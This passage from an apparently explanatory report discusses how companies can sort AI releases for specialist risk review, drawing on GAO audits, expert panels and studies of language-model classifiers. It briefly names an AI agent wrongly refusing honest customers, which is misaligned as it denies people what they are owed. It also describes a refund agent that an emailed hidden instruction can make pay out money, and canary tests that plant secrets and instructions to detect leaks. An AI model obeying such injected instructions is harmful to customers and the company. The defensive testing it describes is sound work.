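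GAO's *Energy Policy Act of 2005* (2009) found frequent misuse. Some offices had approved several wells in one decision, approved projects that did not meet the law's criteria, or allowed drilling after the time limit had passed. Officials in 85% of the field offices sampled had not followed the Bureau's guidance correctly, most often by failing to adequately justify using the exclusion. Offices also applied the same category differently because of vague terms such as "maintenance of a minor activity".

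GAO warned that its sample of 215 decisions could not represent all of them, and many of the violations were technical. GAO also counted violations, not environmental damage, so nobody knows how many harmful wells escaped review.

The Bureau had also decided that staff could use the new exclusions without checking for extraordinary circumstances, such as a threatened species or a historic site nearby. Staff must make that check before they use an ordinary exclusion. An AI company that lets routine products skip review should keep a similar check, so that an otherwise ordinary chatbot still goes to a specialist if many of its users are children.

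GAO recommended clearer guidance, standard checklists and more oversight. The Bureau issued new guidance in 2010, but an industry group sued, and a court blocked it in 2011 because the Bureau had not followed rulemaking procedure. GAO eventually closed all its recommendations as not implemented. A company can correct its own triggers much faster, as long as someone checks whether they work.

### Panels

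Experts can consider details that no trigger mentions, but they don't always agree. Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026), in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, asked five AI ethics experts to classify two systems under the AI Act. All five considered a tool that ranks job applicants high-risk. They disagreed about a tool that analyses medical scans. Three called it high-risk, one thought the Act prohibited it, and one could not tell. The experts were not lawyers. The researchers had picked the second tool because its classification was debatable, so experts may agree more often about ordinary products.

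The disagreement matters in law because it is about whether the tool is regulated or illegal. It matters much less for triage, since a sensible company would send the tool to specialists on any of those three answers.

Agreement among raters can also be misleading. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), in which four raters sorted 87 of the Act's requirements, warns that agreement among people with the same professional background shows that they are consistent but not that they are right. Four security specialists could all agree that the refund agent is safe from attackers without considering the customers it wrongly refuses, so a panel should include people from every field.

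Panels also take a lot of specialist time. If four specialists each spend ten minutes on each of 1,000 releases, they use 667 hours. A company with 1,000 specialist hours would have 333 left, or about 1.6 hours for each of the 214 flagged cases, compared with 4.7 without the panel. A panel therefore makes most sense for cases that a faster method cannot settle.

### AI models

Several studies published in 2026 tested language models on tasks like these, with very different results. The most favourable results come from appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, which classified 628 German AI startups by their riskiest product. Five models each classified the products under the AI Act, and the study used the most common answer. The models flagged all 142 startups that human reviewers considered high-risk. They wrongly flagged 55 of the other 417, or 13%.

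These figures probably overstate the models' accuracy. The reviewers saw the models' answers before giving their own, so they may have accepted some mistakes. The institute also left out 69 startups (11%) that it could not classify, which are the cases a sort is most likely to get wrong. For example, a program that monitors batteries could be high-risk if a customer relied on it for safety. appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) found that 40% of systems could not be clearly classified under the draft law. If 11% of a company's 1,000 releases were unclear and it sent them all to specialists, it could add 110 cases to the 214. The institute's software also resolved ties in favour of the lower risk, but a company that wants to miss as few risky systems as possible should favour the higher one.

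*AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that looks up the AI Act's text before answering. The system found 88% of the high-risk scenarios, and 82% of those it flagged were high-risk. But a language model had written all 339 scenarios to fit particular categories, so they were probably clearer than descriptions of real products.

Both studies tested legal classification, not the ability to find serious problems. The refund agent is probably not high-risk under the Act, so a perfect legal classifier would put it in a lower category even if a stranger's email could make it pay out money.

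Models did worse when they had to find the risks themselves. In *PIA-Bench*, Zheng, Mai and colleagues (2026) gave five models descriptions of 73 US government systems and asked each model for up to ten privacy risks per system. They compared the answers with 451 risks the agencies had documented. Each model found, on average, fewer than half of the documented risks. The models missed about 30% of the risks involving unauthorised access, but 91% of those involving people's ability to see, correct or challenge an agency's records or decisions about them.

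All five models were small, so the strongest models would probably do better. The agencies' lists may also have been incomplete, so some of the models' other answers could have been real risks. Still, uneven performance is especially dangerous in a shared sort. A model with these weaknesses would often flag that an attacker could reach the refund agent's customer records, but rarely flag that customers cannot contest a refusal. The company's security specialists would keep receiving good cases, so the company might conclude that the sort works well.

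Models may also rate risk too low when a description is reassuring. Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, gave five models and 50 security and IT professionals the same 18 answers from a fictional supplier, most of them positive. On a scale from 0 to 10, the models rated the supplier's risk at 1.94 on average and the professionals at 3.60. The question had no correct answer, so the professionals may have been too cautious. But if a company called in a specialist for any rating of 3 or more, the professionals' average rating would lead to a review and the models' would not. If the gap is consistent, the company can correct for it with a lower threshold for the models.

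The balance between misses and false alarms matters as much as overall accuracy. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) compared five ways of using a language model to sort live security alerts, and found that having the model review its own answers worked no better than asking it once. The best method dismissed 40.4% of the alerts that came from attacks, while its published scores imply that about 99% of the alerts it flagged were genuine. A first sort for releases needs to miss few risky systems, even if it raises more false alarms, because a false alarm takes a few hours of a specialist's time and a miss can put a dangerous product on sale.

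A company can limit these errors by having the model collect facts and leaving the sorting to fixed rules. In the tool that Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues tested, a model reads a system's documentation and supports each fact with a quotation, a person can correct the facts, and an ordinary program then applies the Act's rules. Most of the experts judged all 15 of its facts correct. But the tool looks for 44 facts about each system, and the documentation left 38 of them unknown for one system and 39 for the other. The company would need to decide which missing facts should send a case to a specialist.

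### Sorting again after release

Even a correct result goes out of date. *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows* (Kota, 2026) cites surveys by the technology site VentureBeat of companies that test AI before release. Roughly 42% to 52% of them had released an agent or LLM feature in the past year that passed their tests and later failed in use. In the October survey, about half of these failures reached customers.

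The percentages count companies with at least one failure, not the share of systems that fail. If a company releases 100 features a year and each has a 0.6% chance of failing, there is a 45% chance that at least one will fail. The percentages also count a leak of customer data the same as a minor fault, and the companies that answered may not be typical. The surveys are good evidence that passing a test does not rule out failure, but they do not give a failure rate for the 1,000 releases.

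According to Microsoft, an agent's risks depend on which models and tools a team connects, what permissions the agent has and what it remembers from earlier use. At least five kinds of change should therefore trigger a new sort:

| Change | Example at the retailer | New risk |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The vendor replaces the underlying LLM | The new model may obey hidden instructions that the old one ignored |
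| Tools | The agent can now issue gift cards | An attacker has another way to take money |
| Data | The agent can search old complaints | Some complaints mention customers' health |
| Permissions | The refund limit rises from £50 to £500 | Each mistake costs more |
| Users | The retailer opens the agent to customers in another country | Nobody has tested it on their language or habits |

Changing the data a product uses can change its legal risk class. According to the appliedAI Institute for Europe, software that plans staff shifts from expected customer numbers might be low-risk, but could easily become high-risk if it used employees' characteristics.

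Filling in the form again will miss some new risks. After the vendor updates the LLM, the refund agent still reads email and pays refunds, so the product team would give the same answers and get the same result. The retailer also has to rerun its tests. Kota recommends recording, for each test, which changes should trigger a rerun.

Gradual changes are also easy to miss. If the retailer raises the refund limit by £10 a month, each increase may seem too small to need a review. Murphy and Matthews warn that teams can come to accept more risk through many small decisions like these. The retailer should therefore compare each version with the one that specialists last approved, not with last month's.

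Incident reports can help correct the sorting rules. After an incident, the company should check whether the sort had sent that system to a specialist. If it had, the specialist's review needs improving. If not, the company can look for a feature that would have flagged the system, then test a rule based on that feature on past releases. This shows which other systems need a review and how many false alarms the rule would add. Suppose the refund agent emails a customer's address to a stranger. A rule that flags every system that sends email might add 300 cases and more than double the specialists' work, while a rule that flags only systems that both send email and read strangers' messages might add 40.

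Microsoft uses reported problems to revise its policies and safeguards, and in 2025 it adopted formal response plans for 13 kinds of incident. But reports cover only the harms that someone notices. A customer whose refund goes to a thief will probably complain, while one whose refund the agent wrongly refuses may just give up.

### Safeguards and their costs

Each field can set its own triggers on the shared form. The ethics team might ask to see every system that can refuse a customer something, even if the other teams consider it routine. The teams are then less likely to all miss the refund agent because of one badly written question. However, more releases will be delayed. If each of the four fields wrongly flags 10% of the 980 sound releases and their errors are independent, 337 releases will wait for at least one specialist, compared with 196 under the single sort. Each field would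 handle only 98 false alarms.

Specialists should also have the right to call any case in for review, whatever the result of the sort. To do this, they need to see what the sort didn't flag. Reading a one-minute summary of each of the 786 unflagged releases would take about 13 hours. Product teams would face some unexpected delays and might press managers to restrict the right. Relying on those teams to ask for help is a poor substitute. The employees Schnitzer and colleagues studied rated access to an expert very highly, but only 6 of the 67 who used only the questionnaire opened the expert's contact details.

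Audits find more if the company aims them at likely mistakes, such as unflagged agents that handle money or forms with many missing answers. If targeting raises each missed problem's chance of being among the 79 audited cases from 10% to 50%, the chance of including at least one of the two rises from 19% to 75%. But the company can't use a targeted audit to estimate how many problems the sort misses overall, so it should still pick some cases at random. If specialists examine the 79 cases as thoroughly as the flagged ones, they have 293 cases to examine, and the time for each falls from 4.7 times the original to 3.4 times.

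A company can measure the first sort's sensitivity directly by planting risky test cases. A specialist could invent an agent that reads strangers' emails and can change customers' bank details, then submit it through the normal intake. If the sort catches 18 of 20 such cases, its estimated sensitivity is 90%, but the true figure could plausibly be between 68% and 99%. Catching 90 of 100 would narrow the range to about 82% to 95%, but somebody would have to write 100 convincing cases and withdraw the flagged ones before reviewers spent time on them. Because the specialist who invents a case also knows how to describe it accurately, the company should have an ordinary product team fill in the form from the invented design if it wants to test a questionnaire properly.

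The company can also plant tests in the product. Kota suggests putting a made-up secret in a private document and a harmless instruction in a public one, then checking that the secret never appears in an answer, a link or an outgoing message. The retailer could add a fictional customer to its database and, after every model update, email the agent from another address to ask where that customer lives. Running this test on every agent could catch a leak in a system that the first sort had wrongly cleared. The retailer would need a different test, with planted complaints in imperfect English, to check whether the agent refuses honest customers.
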